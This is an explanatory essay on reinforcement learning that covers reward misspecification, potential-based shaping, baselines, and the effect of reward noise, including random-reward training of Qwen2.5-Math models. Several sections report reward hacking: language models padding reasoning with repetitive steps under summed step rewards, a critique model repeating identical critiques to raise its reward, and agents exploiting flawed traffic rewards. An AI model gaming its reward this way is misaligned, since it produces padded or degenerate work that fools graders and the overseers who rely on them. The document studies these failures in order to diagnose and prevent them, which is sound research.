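Suppose an agent starts five steps from a goal and has at most 100 steps. Each step towards the goal earns 1, each step away earns 0, and reaching the goal earns another 10. Walking straight there earns 5 + 10 = 15, while going back and forth for 100 steps earns 50.

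Raising the prize can't make the direct route best for an agent that can keep track of time. Any prize above 45 makes the direct route better than endless back-and-forth, but such an agent can do better still by going back and forth for 94 steps, earning 47, and then walking to the goal for another 15, for a total of 62. A bigger prize adds the same amount to this plan as to the direct route.

The discount factor also affects which behaviour is worth more. With γ = 0.9 and no time limit, going back and forth forever is worth 5.3 and the direct route is worth 10.7. With γ = 0.99, going back and forth is worth 50.3 and the direct route 14.5. Raising γ to make the agent consider distant consequences can therefore cause a previously harmless bonus to favour going back and forth over the direct route.

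Knox, in *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, uses nearly the same reward as an example of a mistake. Its return is the number of steps taken towards the goal, so the agent maximises it by taking as many of those steps as possible. Knox's alternative is a reward of −1 per step until the agent reaches the goal, which makes the return equal to minus the time taken.

However, step costs can also favour the wrong behaviour when an episode can end badly. Suppose each step gives a reward of −1, a pit two steps away gives −10, and a goal 25 steps away gives +10. Falling into the pit earns −2 − 10 = −12, and reaching the goal earns −25 + 10 = −15. The agent gets a higher return by heading for the pit, and an observer might conclude that it hasn't learned to avoid danger. The goal becomes the better choice if it is fewer than 22 steps away, or if the designer lowers the step cost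 below about 0.87.

Some published reward functions favour the wrong behaviour. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) compared a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. Of the nine reward functions that allowed the comparison, seven gave the crash a higher return. The mistake is easy to make. If a car earns 1 point for each of four stretches of progress and loses 1 for crashing, it finishes with 3 points, while the parked car has none.

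### Repetition in language models

Language models can get into similar loops when a reward model scores each step of their reasoning and training adds up the scores. If every step scores 0.9, a five-step solution earns 4.5, and a repetitive 50-step solution earns 45. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, cites research that identifies adding up the scores as a primary cause of reward hacking with step-level reward models. Using the minimum of the future rewards instead of their sum greatly reduces the problem. Both solutions then earn 0.9, so the model gains nothing by padding its answer.

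Another survey, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), describes studies in which models added correct but unnecessary steps to mathematical arguments without getting more answers right. In *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025), the reward from two step-level reward models rose quickly while the text became repetitive and accuracy fell. This did not happen with a third reward model, which tied the reward for each step to the final outcome.

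*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a case much like the boat. A model learned to write critiques, and part of its reward depended on how closely they matched human ones. Late in training, it began to repeat identical critiques. Its reward for matching rose while its reward for the final outcome fell. In response, the researchers told the grader to check for repeated arguments first.

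### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell looked for bonuses that can't change which policy is best. Their method gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds to the reward for moving from s to s′

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The theorem states that the policies that are optimal with this bonus are exactly those that are optimal without it, whatever the environment. The proof adds up the discounted bonuses over an episode of T steps:

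[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γ^(T−1)[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_(T−1))].

Each potential except the first and last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, always multiplied by the same power of γ. They cancel, which is why mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. As *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) writes the result, the shaped return G′ is

G′ = G + γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

The middle term vanishes if the potential of every terminal state is zero. It also vanishes in a task that never ends, provided γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. In both cases, shaping shifts the expected return of every policy by the same amount, because the policy doesn't affect the starting state s₀. The ranking of policies therefore stays the same.

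For the goal five steps away, let Φ(s) be minus the distance to the goal, with no discounting. A step towards the goal now earns 1 and a step away loses 1, so going back and forth earns nothing overall, while the direct route still earns 15. On Klassen's track, each step backwards now subtracts the bonus of 3, so one step forward and one back give a total reward of −2, as they did before shaping.

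Bahrpeyma (2026) points out in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that, with discounting, a single loop can still earn a positive bonus. With γ = 0.9 and the same potential, the agent's first step forward and back earns a discounted bonus of 0.95. If it loops forever, its bonuses add up to 5, the same total it would collect on the way to the goal, so looping gives it no advantage.

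The condition on terminal states matters in practice because software usually cuts episodes off at a time limit. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) warns that shaping can change the optimal policy if an episode can end in a state with a non-zero potential. Suppose there is no discounting and Φ(s) is 20 minus the distance to the goal, except at the goal, where it is zero. An agent that starts five steps away and reaches the goal gets the prize of 10 and a total bonus of −15, for a return of −5. If it instead waits next to the goal until time runs out, it gets 19 − 15 = 4. Treating the potential as zero at the cut-off fixes this, because waiting then earns −15.

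According to the theorem, potential-based shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged, so it can't correct a mistake in the original reward. If OpenAI's researchers had added it to the CoastRunners score, circling in the lagoon would still have scored higher than finishing the race. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the agent will learn faster. In *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), adding a constant to every potential made shaping more effective, although in theory this should not change the optimal policy.

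Bahrpeyma notes that potential-based shaping is the only bonus that is safe in every environment. Other bonuses, including some curiosity bonuses, can be safe under extra conditions.

### Shaping as a baseline

For a policy gradient that uses full returns, the telescoping sum has a stronger consequence. Let G_t be the unshaped return from step t onwards. Starting the sum at step t, with terminal potentials of zero, gives a shaped return of

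G′_t = G_t − Φ(s_t).

The update for that step is therefore (G_t − Φ(s_t)) ∇ log π(a_t | s_t). The potential acts as a baseline that depends on the state but not on the action, so it does not change the expected gradient. Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023) prove this in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* and show that shaping can increase the variance.

The formula for the minimum-variance baseline b* shows when this happens. In a one-step task with a single parameter, shaping changes the variance by

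E[g²] · Φ · (Φ − 2b*).

If b* is positive, the variance rises when Φ is negative or more than twice b*. In the two-armed bandit with rewards of 1 and 0 and p = 0.5, b* is 0.5. Setting Φ to 1 therefore leaves the variance at 0.0625, while setting Φ to 3 raises it to 1.56.

This is a problem for the common advice to set the potential close to the value of the best policy. Gupta and colleagues point out that such a potential may be far too high for the mediocre policy an agent starts with. If the potential is instead minus the distance, subtracting it adds the distance to every return. Without another baseline, this positive offset makes the agent more likely to repeat whatever it has just done.

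Shaping full returns also does not help an agent that never succeeds. In the task with 20 binary choices, suppose the potential is the number of correct choices so far. In a failed episode, the shaped return from step t is −Φ(s_t), whichever action the agent takes at that step. Failed episodes, which would produce no update without shaping, now produce noisy updates that carry almost no information about which choices were right.

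Shaping can help when the agent relies on a critic. If the critic's prediction is V, the one-step error with shaping is

δ′ = r + γ[Φ(s′) + V(s′)] − [Φ(s) + V(s)],

which is the error the agent would get without shaping if its critic predicted Φ + V. Shaping therefore gives an untrained critic a head start. In the 20-choice task with λ = 0 and a critic that starts at zero, a correct choice before the last gets an advantage of 1 straight away, and a wrong one gets 0. The cost is the usual one for a low λ: if the potentials are misleading, the gradient is biased until the critic corrects for them.

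*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization Are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) proves a similar result for methods that learn action values. Shaping produces the same updates as adding the potential to the agent's initial action values.

### Comparing the returns

The reward is at fault if the stuck behaviour has a higher return than the intended one. Both returns should account for every bonus, step cost, clipping rule, discount and time limit used in training. Knox and colleagues apply the same idea before training when they compare crashed and parked cars.

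*Q-Learning Lab* (Jueng, 2026) shows why watching the agent is not enough. In this teaching tool, an agent moves around a small grid with a reward of +10 at the goal, a penalty of 0.1 per ordinary step and a discount factor of 0.95. Pits normally give −10, but students can change that value. The agent goes into pits whether students set the pit reward to +5 or +20. The table gives the discounted return from the start, which is four steps from the nearest pit and eight from the goal.

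| Pit reward | Return from the pit | Return from the goal | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| +5 | 4.0 | 6.4 | The agent has explored too little |
| +20 | 16.9 | 6.4 | The reward favours the pit |

The pit becomes the better choice when its reward exceeds about 7.8. Someone who forgot to discount would calculate a threshold of 9.6 and so misdiagnose an agent that chose a pit worth 9. Jueng's agent uses Q-learning, which estimates action values, but the same comparison applies to policy gradients.

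When outcomes are uncertain, the designer has to compare average returns over many episodes. Knox gives an example in which a successful drive earns 10, staying parked earns 0 and a crash earns −50. These rewards rank the outcomes correctly, but a car that succeeds 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time has an average return of 4, so the agent should prefer driving to staying parked. The same holds for any crash rate below one in six, though few passengers would accept a rate close to that.

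### Loops that the reward does not favour

The main objection to this explanation is that an agent may settle in a loop even when its reward favours the goal. A loop that earns some reward isn't necessarily the best policy, as the pit worth 5 shows. The bicycle agent earned reward by circling, but that alone doesn't prove it earned more than it would have by reaching the goal. The boat is stronger evidence for the explanation because OpenAI compared the agent's score with what it could have earned by finishing the race.

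With γ = 0.9, the direct route to the goal five steps away is worth twice as much as looping back and forth. But if early updates have made the loop very likely, the agent may almost never reach the goal and learn what the direct route is worth. It is then much like the bandit agent that pulls the better arm once in a hundred tries.

A bad reward can also leave an agent stuck after the designer has corrected the reward. If the agent has learned to choose a loop 99% of the time, it rarely samples the alternative that now earns more, so it changes slowly. Comparing returns under the new reward would correctly show that the agent is failing to learn, even though the old reward caused the habit.

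A reward function can reward the wrong behaviour while the agent also fails to maximise it. In the example with a 100-step limit, an agent that goes back and forth until the end earns 50, while the best policy under that reward earns 62. Better training would get the agent to the goal, but only on step 99.

In other tasks, better training makes the outcome worse. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) trained agents of different capacities on nine flawed rewards. In some cases, performance on the true objective fell sharply once the agents became capable enough. One flawed traffic reward in the study counts speeds only on highways, so an agent can raise it by pushing congestion onto local streets.

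## Does noise only slow learning, or change what is learned?

Noise that averages to zero leaves the expected gradient unchanged. In the classical account from optimisation theory, such noise therefore only slows learning, because the agent needs more samples or smaller steps to reach the same policy. In a rival account, noise also affects which policy the agent ends up with, and two gradient estimates with the same mean and variance can lead to different policies.

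The classical account rests on a bound that Chung and colleagues take as their target. Suppose the slope of the objective J changes by at most L per unit of change in θ. Then an update with step size α and gradient estimate g satisfies

E[J after] − J before ≥ (α − Lα²/2) |E[g]|² − (Lα²/2) Var[g].

The first term is the progress an exact gradient would make, and the second is the penalty for noise. The penalty shrinks with α², so a small enough step makes it harmless. In the two-armed bandit, L is about 0.096. At p = 0.5, with rewards of 1 and 0 and no baseline, the bound guarantees progress for any step size below about 10. With rewards of 101 and 100, the limit falls to about 0.0005. The agent must then take steps about 20,000 times smaller, but it still moves towards the better arm.

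The bound depends on g only through its mean and variance. Chung and colleagues tested the account by holding both fixed and changing something else.

### Equal variance, different policies

Two baselines at equal distances above and below the minimum-variance baseline b* give the same variance, as well as the same expected gradient.

Chung and colleagues used a bandit with three arms that always give rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0. The agent followed the natural policy gradient with a step size of 0.025. Its starting preferences of 0, 3 and 5 gave the best arm a probability of about 0.6%, the middle arm 12% and the worst arm 88%. They plotted fifteen learning curves for each of four baselines.

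| Baseline | What the fifteen runs did |
|---|---|
| b* − 0.5 | Quickly became almost deterministic, some of them on the middle arm |
| b* | Spread out, and some settled on the middle arm |
| b* + 0.5 | All reached the best arm, staying close to the path of the exact gradient |
| The policy's value V | All reached the best arm, though slowly |

The first and third rows have equal variance but different outcomes. The signs of the updates can explain this difference, but their size can't. For example, a policy that has mostly stopped choosing the worst arm might now choose the three arms with probabilities of 0.05, 0.90 and 0.05. The natural gradient changes the pulled arm's preference by α(r − b)/π. For this policy b* is 0.505, and α = 1 gives the following changes.

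| Baseline | Variance relative to the minimum | Pull of best arm | Pull of middle arm | Pull of worst arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b* − 0.5 = 0.005 | 2.1 | +19.9 | +0.77 | −0.1 |
| b* = 0.505 | 1 | +9.9 | +0.22 | −10.1 |
| V = 0.68 | 1.1 | +6.4 | +0.02 | −13.6 |
| 0.85 | 1.5 | +3.0 | −0.17 | −17.0 |
| b* + 0.5 = 1.005 | 2.1 | −0.1 | −0.34 | −20.1 |

The agent pulls the middle arm nine times in ten, so that column matters most. With the low baseline, each pull makes the agent more likely to choose the same arm again, which is committal behaviour, while with the high baseline each pull makes it less likely to. The minimum-variance baseline of 0.505 is below the middle arm's reward of 0.7, so it leads to committal behaviour.

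Chung and colleagues prove this for the same bandit. The natural gradient has a positive probability of converging to a worse arm when it uses the minimum-variance baseline. A baseline between the best and second-best rewards, such as 0.85, makes it converge to the best arm with probability 1, even though the variance is larger.

In a two-armed bandit with rewards of 1 and 0 and a baseline of b* + ε, the value of ε can change which arm the agent learns to choose. If ε is below −1, the agent can get stuck on the worse arm. If ε is between −1 and 1, it converges to the better arm in probability. If ε is 1 or more, θ eventually exceeds any threshold, but the proof doesn't show that it stays there. Baselines with ε = 2 and ε = −2 have equal variance at every policy, but only ε = −2 can leave the agent stuck on the worse arm.

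These results are consistent with the classical bound. The natural gradient's variance is unbounded, so for any fixed step size there are some policies where the penalty exceeds the progress and the bound gives no guarantee. But the bound doesn't show which of two equally noisy agents will fail.

Chung and colleagues suggest that variance still matters near the corners, where one arm has almost all the probability, but not elsewhere. Sampling from an even mixture of the current policy and a uniform one, with importance weights to correct for the change, increases variance when the policy is close to uniform and reduces it near the corners, yet convergence improves. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* weakens even this interpretation, because its value-baseline proof doesn't require bounded variance.

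### How far the result carries over

Chung and colleagues tested whether the same thing happens in tasks with many steps, using a ten-by-ten grid divided into four rooms. Two rooms next to the starting room contain goals worth 0.6 and 0.3 (about 0.54 and 0.27 after discounting), and the farthest room contains one worth 1 (about 0.87 after discounting). The researchers computed the exact value of every action before each update, so the only noise came from which states and actions the agent sampled.

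The experiment again used baselines at equal distances from b* in every state, with results averaged over 50 runs. With the natural gradient, lower baselines made the policy's entropy fall faster. At ε = −1, the agent settled on a policy that reached no goal within the time limit. Agents with higher baselines earned more reward and kept more entropy, but they did not fully converge to the best policy either.

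The evidence is weaker for the ordinary policy gradient. In the three-armed bandit, starting from equal probabilities, a few runs with the low baseline had not reached the best arm when training stopped, while all the others had. When training started with a 48.7% probability on each of the two worse arms, some runs with the minimum-variance baseline also failed to reach the best arm before training stopped. But the ordinary gradient eventually recovers from such positions, and Chung and colleagues describe this as an effect on learning speed.

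With the ordinary gradient, the high and low baselines gave nearly the same results in the four rooms. This may be because the baseline shifts were the wrong size for the gap between an action's value and the baseline, which ranged from about 0.001 to 0.1. When the researchers scaled the shifts to match, the results did differ, but the high baseline now led to less reward despite its higher entropy. They write that the differences between the two methods "are not fully understood".

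Results for the ordinary gradient were clearer in a smaller grid, with a goal worth 0.8 nearby and one worth 1 farther away. Negative baselines made agents settle on a goal sooner, sometimes the nearer, less valuable one. But the baselines were constants that also gave the gradient estimates different variances, so the experiment can't separate the effect of commitment from the effect of noise.

Equally noisy updates can provably lead to different final policies under the natural gradient. Evidence for the ordinary gradient suggests that they lead to different learning speeds, which can also leave different policies when training time is limited. Smaller learning rates weakened the effect in the bandit experiments, as the classical account would predict.

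### A gain that survives exact gradients

Another way to test the classical account is to remove the noise and see whether a supposed improvement disappears. Osband (2026), in *Delightful Policy Gradient*, does this with a rule that multiplies each term of the policy gradient by a gate. The gate depends on the action's advantage A and on its surprisal, −log π(a | s), which is large for unlikely actions:

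w = 1 / (1 + exp(−A · surprisal)), and the update is w · A · ∇ log π(a | s).

Osband calls the product of advantage and surprisal "delight". For an action with probability 0.01, the gate keeps 91% of the update if the advantage is +0.5 and 9% if it is −0.5. For an action with probability 0.9, it keeps about half in both cases. The reasoning is that a policy gains little by further suppressing a mistake it already rarely makes, whereas a rare success is worth repeating.

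The gate helps partly through ordinary variance reduction. In a bandit with one correct action and 99 equally likely wrong ones, it reduces the noise from the wrong actions without changing the direction of the expected gradient. At a success rate of one half, averaged over a large batch, the update's misalignment with the true gradient falls to about 4% of what it would be without the gate. This advantage vanishes as batches grow.

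The other part does not vanish. Osband turned MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, into a bandit in which a network guesses the digit and learns only whether it was right. He varied the number of guesses per image from 1 to 100 and tried four baselines. With more guesses, the ordinary gradient improved towards the error rate that the exact gradient, equivalent to unlimited guesses, reaches after 10,000 steps. The gated rule beat that rate with every baseline. When the baseline was the network's own estimate of its success rate, the gated rule needed only one guess per image to match it.

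Reduced sampling noise cannot explain such a result, because the exact gradient has no sampling noise. Osband confirmed this in a simulation of 100 separate ten-way choices, where the gated rule still learned faster when both methods used exact gradients and steps of equal length.

The gate changes how an update divides its effort between problems. Take two questions with two possible answers each, one that the agent gets right 90% of the time and one that it gets right 10% of the time. With no baseline, the expected pushes towards the right answers are:

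| Method | Question at 90% | Question at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy gradient, p(1 − p) | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Gated rule, p(1 − p)/(1 + p) | 0.047 | 0.082 |
| Supervised training on the answers, 1 − p | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The ordinary gradient gives the two questions equal weight, while supervised training gives the harder one nine times the weight of the easier one. The gated rule shifts the weighting slightly towards that of supervised training. On MNIST, it closed roughly half the performance gap between the ordinary gradient and supervised training.

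The rule helps much less when an agent almost never succeeds. In this example the gate always lies between one half and 1, so it can at most double the weight of a hard question relative to an easy one. At a success rate of 0.1%, the push is still only about 0.001. In the exact-gradient simulation, both methods had the same optimum, so the experiment shows that something besides noise controls the speed of learning, but not that noise changes what is learned.

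### Update rules that turn noise into a push

*Delightful Policy Gradient under Distributed Friction* (2026), a follow-up, describes the gated rule as "deliberately biased" and notes that the scale and baseline of the advantage matter more than usual. A reward designer's choice of scale therefore affects the gate. For an action with probability 0.5 and advantages of +0.5 and −0.5, the gates are 0.59 and 0.41. Multiplying all rewards by ten moves them to 0.97 and 0.03.

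Under the gated rule, noise in the reward also no longer averages out. Suppose two actions are equally good, each pays +1 or −1 at random, and the policy gives them probabilities of 0.01 and 0.99. The expected update under the ordinary rule is zero. The gated rule multiplies a +1 for the rare action by 0.99 and a −1 by 0.01, so each try pushes that action up by 0.49 on average. For the common action, the average push is only 0.0025. This moves the policy back towards an even split, although the reward contains no information.

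*Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (2026) studies an extreme version that ignores every action with a negative advantage. This is harmless when the advantages are exact. With the random rewards just described, however, half the pulls would raise the probability of the sampled action and none would lower it, recreating the drift that a constant positive reward causes.

Unbiased reward noise therefore leaves the average update unchanged only if the update is proportional to the reward. Gates, clipping and other non-linear steps can turn the noise into a systematic bias in the updates, which may help or harm learning.

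### The boring areas trap

Vivanti, Sohlberg-Baris and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Symmetric Reward Noising for Reinforcement Learning*, argue that an agent can get trapped when some actions have noisier rewards than others. They mainly analyse Q-learning, with an agent that usually picks the action with the highest running value estimate. They call an action, such as standing still, "boring" if its reward has both a low mean and a low variance.

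In the "broken-armed bandit" experiment, the left arm always gives a reward of 0, and the right arm gives an average reward of 1 with a standard deviation of 2.5. The agents started with the correct preference for the right arm, and the researchers slowly reduced random exploration. All the agents eventually switched to the left arm and stayed there.

The mechanism is easiest to see if the agent ignores future rewards. Each new reward has a weight of 0.05 in the running estimate, so the right arm's estimate varies around 1 with a standard deviation of about 0.4. A run of low rewards eventually takes it below zero, and the agent switches to the left arm. Without exploration, the agent stays there, because the left arm's constant reward keeps its estimate fixed and the agent gets no new evidence about the right arm. With a weight of 0.01, the right arm's estimate would have to fall 5.6 standard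 deviations to reach zero, so the agent would very rarely switch.

Vivanti and colleagues' remedy is to estimate the spread of rewards in different parts of the task and add zero-mean noise where the spread is low, until it matches the spread in the noisiest part. The left arm's estimate then varies too, and can fall below the right arm's. In a test with 100 agents, most ended up on the right arm. The method was inspired by an experiment with people, in which a small amount of noise in the payoffs improved performance and a large amount reduced it.

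The trap doesn't transfer directly to policy gradients, because a softmax agent doesn't switch completely when one estimate drops below another. Vivanti and colleagues also suggest that, in methods with a critic, rewarding the critic for accuracy steers the agent towards predictable, boring actions. Their evidence is that prediction errors were smaller for agents on the left arm. But the left arm's constant reward is easier to predict however the agent got there, so the smaller errors don't show that the critic steered it.

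### Reward noise as a way out

*An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies* (Garg, Tosatto and colleagues, 2021) gives the clearest case of useful reward noise in policy gradients. It studies policies that have put nearly all their probability on a poor action. The usual estimator multiplies the reward minus a baseline, R − b, by a vector whose entries are 1 − π for the action taken and −π for each other action, where π is that action's probability. If the agent takes an action with probability 0.99, that action's preference changes by only 0.01(R − b). Reward noise is scaled down by the same factor, so neither the signal nor the noise moves a stuck agent much.

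Their alternative changes only the preference of the action taken, and changes it by the full R − b. When the baseline equals the policy's average reward, both estimators have the same expected value, but they respond differently to noise. With the alternative, noise moves the preference for a near-certain action up and down at random until other actions become likely enough to try.

Garg and colleagues tested both on a three-armed bandit with average rewards of 0, 0 and 1. They started one of the zero-reward arms with a preference 10 higher than the others, which left the best arm with a probability of about 0.005%. Each agent had 1,000 steps, and the results are averages over 150 runs.

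| Update | Reward noise with standard deviation 1 | No reward noise |
|---|---|---|
| Exact gradient | Learned nothing | Did not learn a good policy |
| Usual estimator | Learned nothing | Did not learn a good policy |
| Alternative estimator | Learned a good policy | Did not learn a good policy |

In the last row, only the noise differs, and it determines whether the agent escapes. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that noise can only slow learning. But the escape requires large steps. With a step size of 0.3, a preference typically wanders by about 9.5 over 1,000 pulls, which is close to the head start of 10. With a step size of 0.03, it would wander by less than 1. Averaging over large batches removes the effect in the same way.

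Bias, as well as noise, can help the alternative estimator. A wrong baseline biases its expected update, and the effect depends on whether the baseline is too high or too low. In a bandit with average rewards of 1, 2 and 3, a baseline of 4 draws the policy towards choosing the actions 18%, 27% and 55% of the time, a mixture from which the agent can easily learn more. A baseline of −4 pushes the policy away from such mixtures and towards always choosing one action. In the experiments, the high starting baseline greatly helped a stuck agent, while the low one made the alternative estimator worse than the usual one even when all actions started out equally likely.

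This bias probably explains much of the benefit in larger tasks. Garg and colleagues trained agents to drive an underpowered car up a hill and swapped the left and right controls halfway through. With the settings that had worked best before the swap, the alternative estimator recovered but the usual one did not. The swap made returns fall far below the critic's predictions, so the critic was too optimistic and the policy's entropy rose. An entropy bonus did not seem to help the usual estimator. The difference between the estimators was smaller on the acrobot task.

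Garg (2021) recalls in *Analysis of an Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies* that the project began as an attempt to reduce variance. The new estimator helped mildly with this in bandits but did not seem worthwhile in larger problems. It became useful when the researchers turned to stuck policies, where its extra variance was an advantage.

### Language models trained on coin tosses

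A more surprising case comes from training a language model on a reward that is pure noise. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 300 steps with GRPO. They varied only the rule for which answers earned 1 and which earned 0. Before training, the model's accuracy was 49.4% on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems.

| An answer earns 1 if | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
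|---|---|
| It is correct | 29.1 |
| It matches the most common of 64 earlier answers | 27.1 |
| It matches a particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss comes up heads | 21.4 |
| It contains a result in the required box | 13.8 |

Rewarding answers at random with a probability of 0.1%, 30% or 70% gave similar gains at different speeds. When no answer earned a reward, nothing changed, as expected.

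The effect depended heavily on the model. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B improved under random rewards only after 100 steps and gained just 4.9 points on AMC, another competition test. General-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved clearly under every reward except the random one. Models from the Llama and OLMo families mostly stayed the same or got worse under spurious rewards.

The effect also depended on the test. On AIME 2024, a harder competition, random rewards raised scores by 10.2 points, compared with 15.3 for correct rewards. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than all the models in the study, rewards other than those for correct answers changed scores by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

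Shao and colleagues traced part of the gain to what they call code reasoning, in which the model writes Python in its reasoning without running it. Before training, 65% of its answers used code reasoning, and those were right 60.9% of the time, against 28.0% for the rest. Training on spurious rewards raised the share to about 90%. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* concludes that much of training's effect on these models is to increase their use of code reasoning.

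We can roughly check that conclusion against the figures. If the success rates of answers with and without code had stayed the same, raising the share that use code from 65% to 90% would have added about 8 points, and a complete switch to code would have added 11.5. The rest of the 21.4-point gain must have come from a higher success rate for at least one of the two kinds of answer.

### Does clipping explain it?

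Rewards assigned by coin toss favour no answer, so each answer's advantage averages zero and the expected gradient without clipping is zero. Shao and colleagues, in the February 2026 revision of their paper, attribute the systematic push seen under random rewards to clipping. GRPO takes its clipping rule from PPO and usually limits the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one to within 20% of 1.

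The clipping rule limits common and rare tokens differently. A token with probability 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, but a probability can't exceed 1, so clipping never stops a lucky reward from raising the token's probability. Its lower limit of 0.68 can still stop a fall. For a token with probability 0.02, both limits, 0.024 and 0.016, can take effect. Clipping therefore tends to favour what the model already does often. If that behaviour is useful, as code reasoning was for Qwen2.5-Math, accuracy rises.

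Chen, Li and colleagues dispute this explanation in *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), after repeating the experiment on the same model. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens. Runs without clipping often improved, and clipping sometimes lowered accuracy. They calculate that the unclipped part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping.

The gains in runs without clipping are much stronger evidence than that calculation, because clipping can't have contributed to them. The calculation is weaker because the unclipped part averages zero, so its sum over many samples grows only with the square root of their number. A correction 17 times smaller would overtake that sum after about 300 independent samples if it always pointed the same way.

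Chen and colleagues found that entropy fell with clipping and rose without it, but lower entropy did not reliably bring higher accuracy. They also show theoretically that random rewards can shift a policy even without clipping. For a policy with two options, entropy falls on average if the more likely option has a probability below 0.824, and rises if the probability is above that. The shift scales with the square of the step size, so it shrinks faster than the step size does.

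Chen and colleagues' explanation is that only strong models benefit from random rewards. A version of Llama-3.1-8B that had learned from a stronger reasoning model improved from 65.6% to 76.6% accuracy within 100 steps of unclipped training on random rewards, before its gradients exploded at around step 150. It made similar gains with clipping. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not make similar gains. On harder training problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy fluctuated with little improvement, while two stronger models still improved.

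The pattern is informative, but the mathematics behind it doesn't explain the gains. Chen and colleagues measure the "damage" from random rewards as the advantage that correct answers lose compared with accurate grading. When n of G answers are correct, the average damage is n(G − n)/G. This equals the total advantage correct answers would have had under accurate grading, so random rewards leave them with none on average. The average damage is also the same for 2 correct answers out of 16 as for 14.

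### Memorised problems and low starting scores

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the experiment with random and inverted rewards and attributed the test-score gains to contamination, as the model had already seen the test problems. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of each problem's text, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports this explanation by identifying layers that appear to switch the network from reasoning to recalling answers.

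Chen and colleagues reply that the smaller Qwen-Math model didn't improve despite possible contamination. This shows that contamination isn't sufficient for improvement. They also reply that the distilled Llama improved, but this doesn't show that contamination is unnecessary, because they write that the Llama's base and teacher models both show contamination on MATH-500.

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu question the starting scores. They argue that training said to improve reasoning should at least beat the untrained model when its prompt includes a few worked examples, which requires no training. This is a serious concern because Shao and colleagues found Qwen2.5-Math-7B so sensitive to its prompt that even irrelevant text sometimes produced a high score before training. Some of the 21.4 points may therefore come from the model responding better to the prompt.

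*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) shows how much the prompt can matter during training as well. It trained versions of OLMo-2 on random rewards, with random tokens in place of the questions. Adding an instruction to solve a mathematics problem gave sharply different results from the random tokens alone. Two versions also responded differently to identical answers and rewards. The paper concludes that the prompt can draw out useful behaviour, which some of the random updates then reinforce.

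*Checking the Checkers* considers the question open because the studies use different prompts, clipping rules and models. Researchers could settle it by training one model with and without clipping, testing it on problems written after its training data, and comparing the results with those of the untrained model using its best prompt. Meanwhile, researchers who propose a new reward for language models can repeat the training with rewards assigned by coin toss. If scores rise about as much, the new reward's content probably didn't cause the improvement.

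## Is a stuck agent short of exploration or short of gradient?

An agent's learning curve may be flat because the agent never tries the better action and so lacks evidence for it. The curve may also be flat because the gradient is too small to change the agent's policy, even though the agent has all the evidence it needs.

Suppose an agent chooses between two arms and bases each update on 100 pulls. It pulls the better arm with probability 0.001, and the worse arm gives no reward. In about nine batches out of ten, the agent never pulls the better arm, so its gradient estimate is exactly zero. If the better arm's reward is 1,000, the agent is short of exploration, because the exact gradient is about 1 and following it with a step size of 0.1 would raise the arm's probability to one half within 13 updates. If the reward is only 1, the agent is short of gradient, because the exact gradient is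 0.001 and the same climb would take about 10,000 updates even with perfect knowledge of both arms. A step size 1,000 times larger would make the second climb as fast as the first, so the diagnosis depends on how large a step the rest of the task allows.

With pass-or-fail rewards, an agent that is short of exploration is usually short of gradient too, because the success rate p determines both how often the agent sees a success and the exact gradient, p(1 − p). To tell which shortage is keeping the agent stuck, researchers have to change one part of the training and leave the rest alone.

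| Change | If the agent is short of exploration | If the agent is short of gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Use exact gradients | It improves | It stays stuck |
| Try every action often, with importance weights | It improves | It stays stuck, because the expected update is the same |
| Use a smaller step size from the start | It may avoid committing too early | It learns even more slowly |
| Add an entropy bonus | It may find the better action | It improves only if the bonus happens to push towards better actions |

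Without importance weights, trying every action also changes the expected update. In the bandit with rewards of 1 and 0, an agent at p = 0.01 that picks at random a tenth of the time pulls the better arm in 5.9% of trials, which raises its expected update from 0.0099 to 0.058. If the agent recovered, we would know that random actions help, but not whether it had been short of exploration or short of gradient.

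Exact gradients from the start would keep a bandit agent from ever drifting down to p = 0.01, but an agent already there recovers only slowly, even with exact gradients. Lack of exploration can therefore cause a shortage of gradient that remains after the lack of exploration is fixed.

### A two-goal world and 800 step sizes

Jordan and colleagues changed the step size. In their two-goal world, the agent starts near the bottom of a unit square and moves up to 0.05 units in each direction per step. The nearby goal is about 8 steps away and the distant one about 16. With rewards of 1 and 10 and a penalty of 0.01 per step, the direct routes earn about 0.9 and 9.8.

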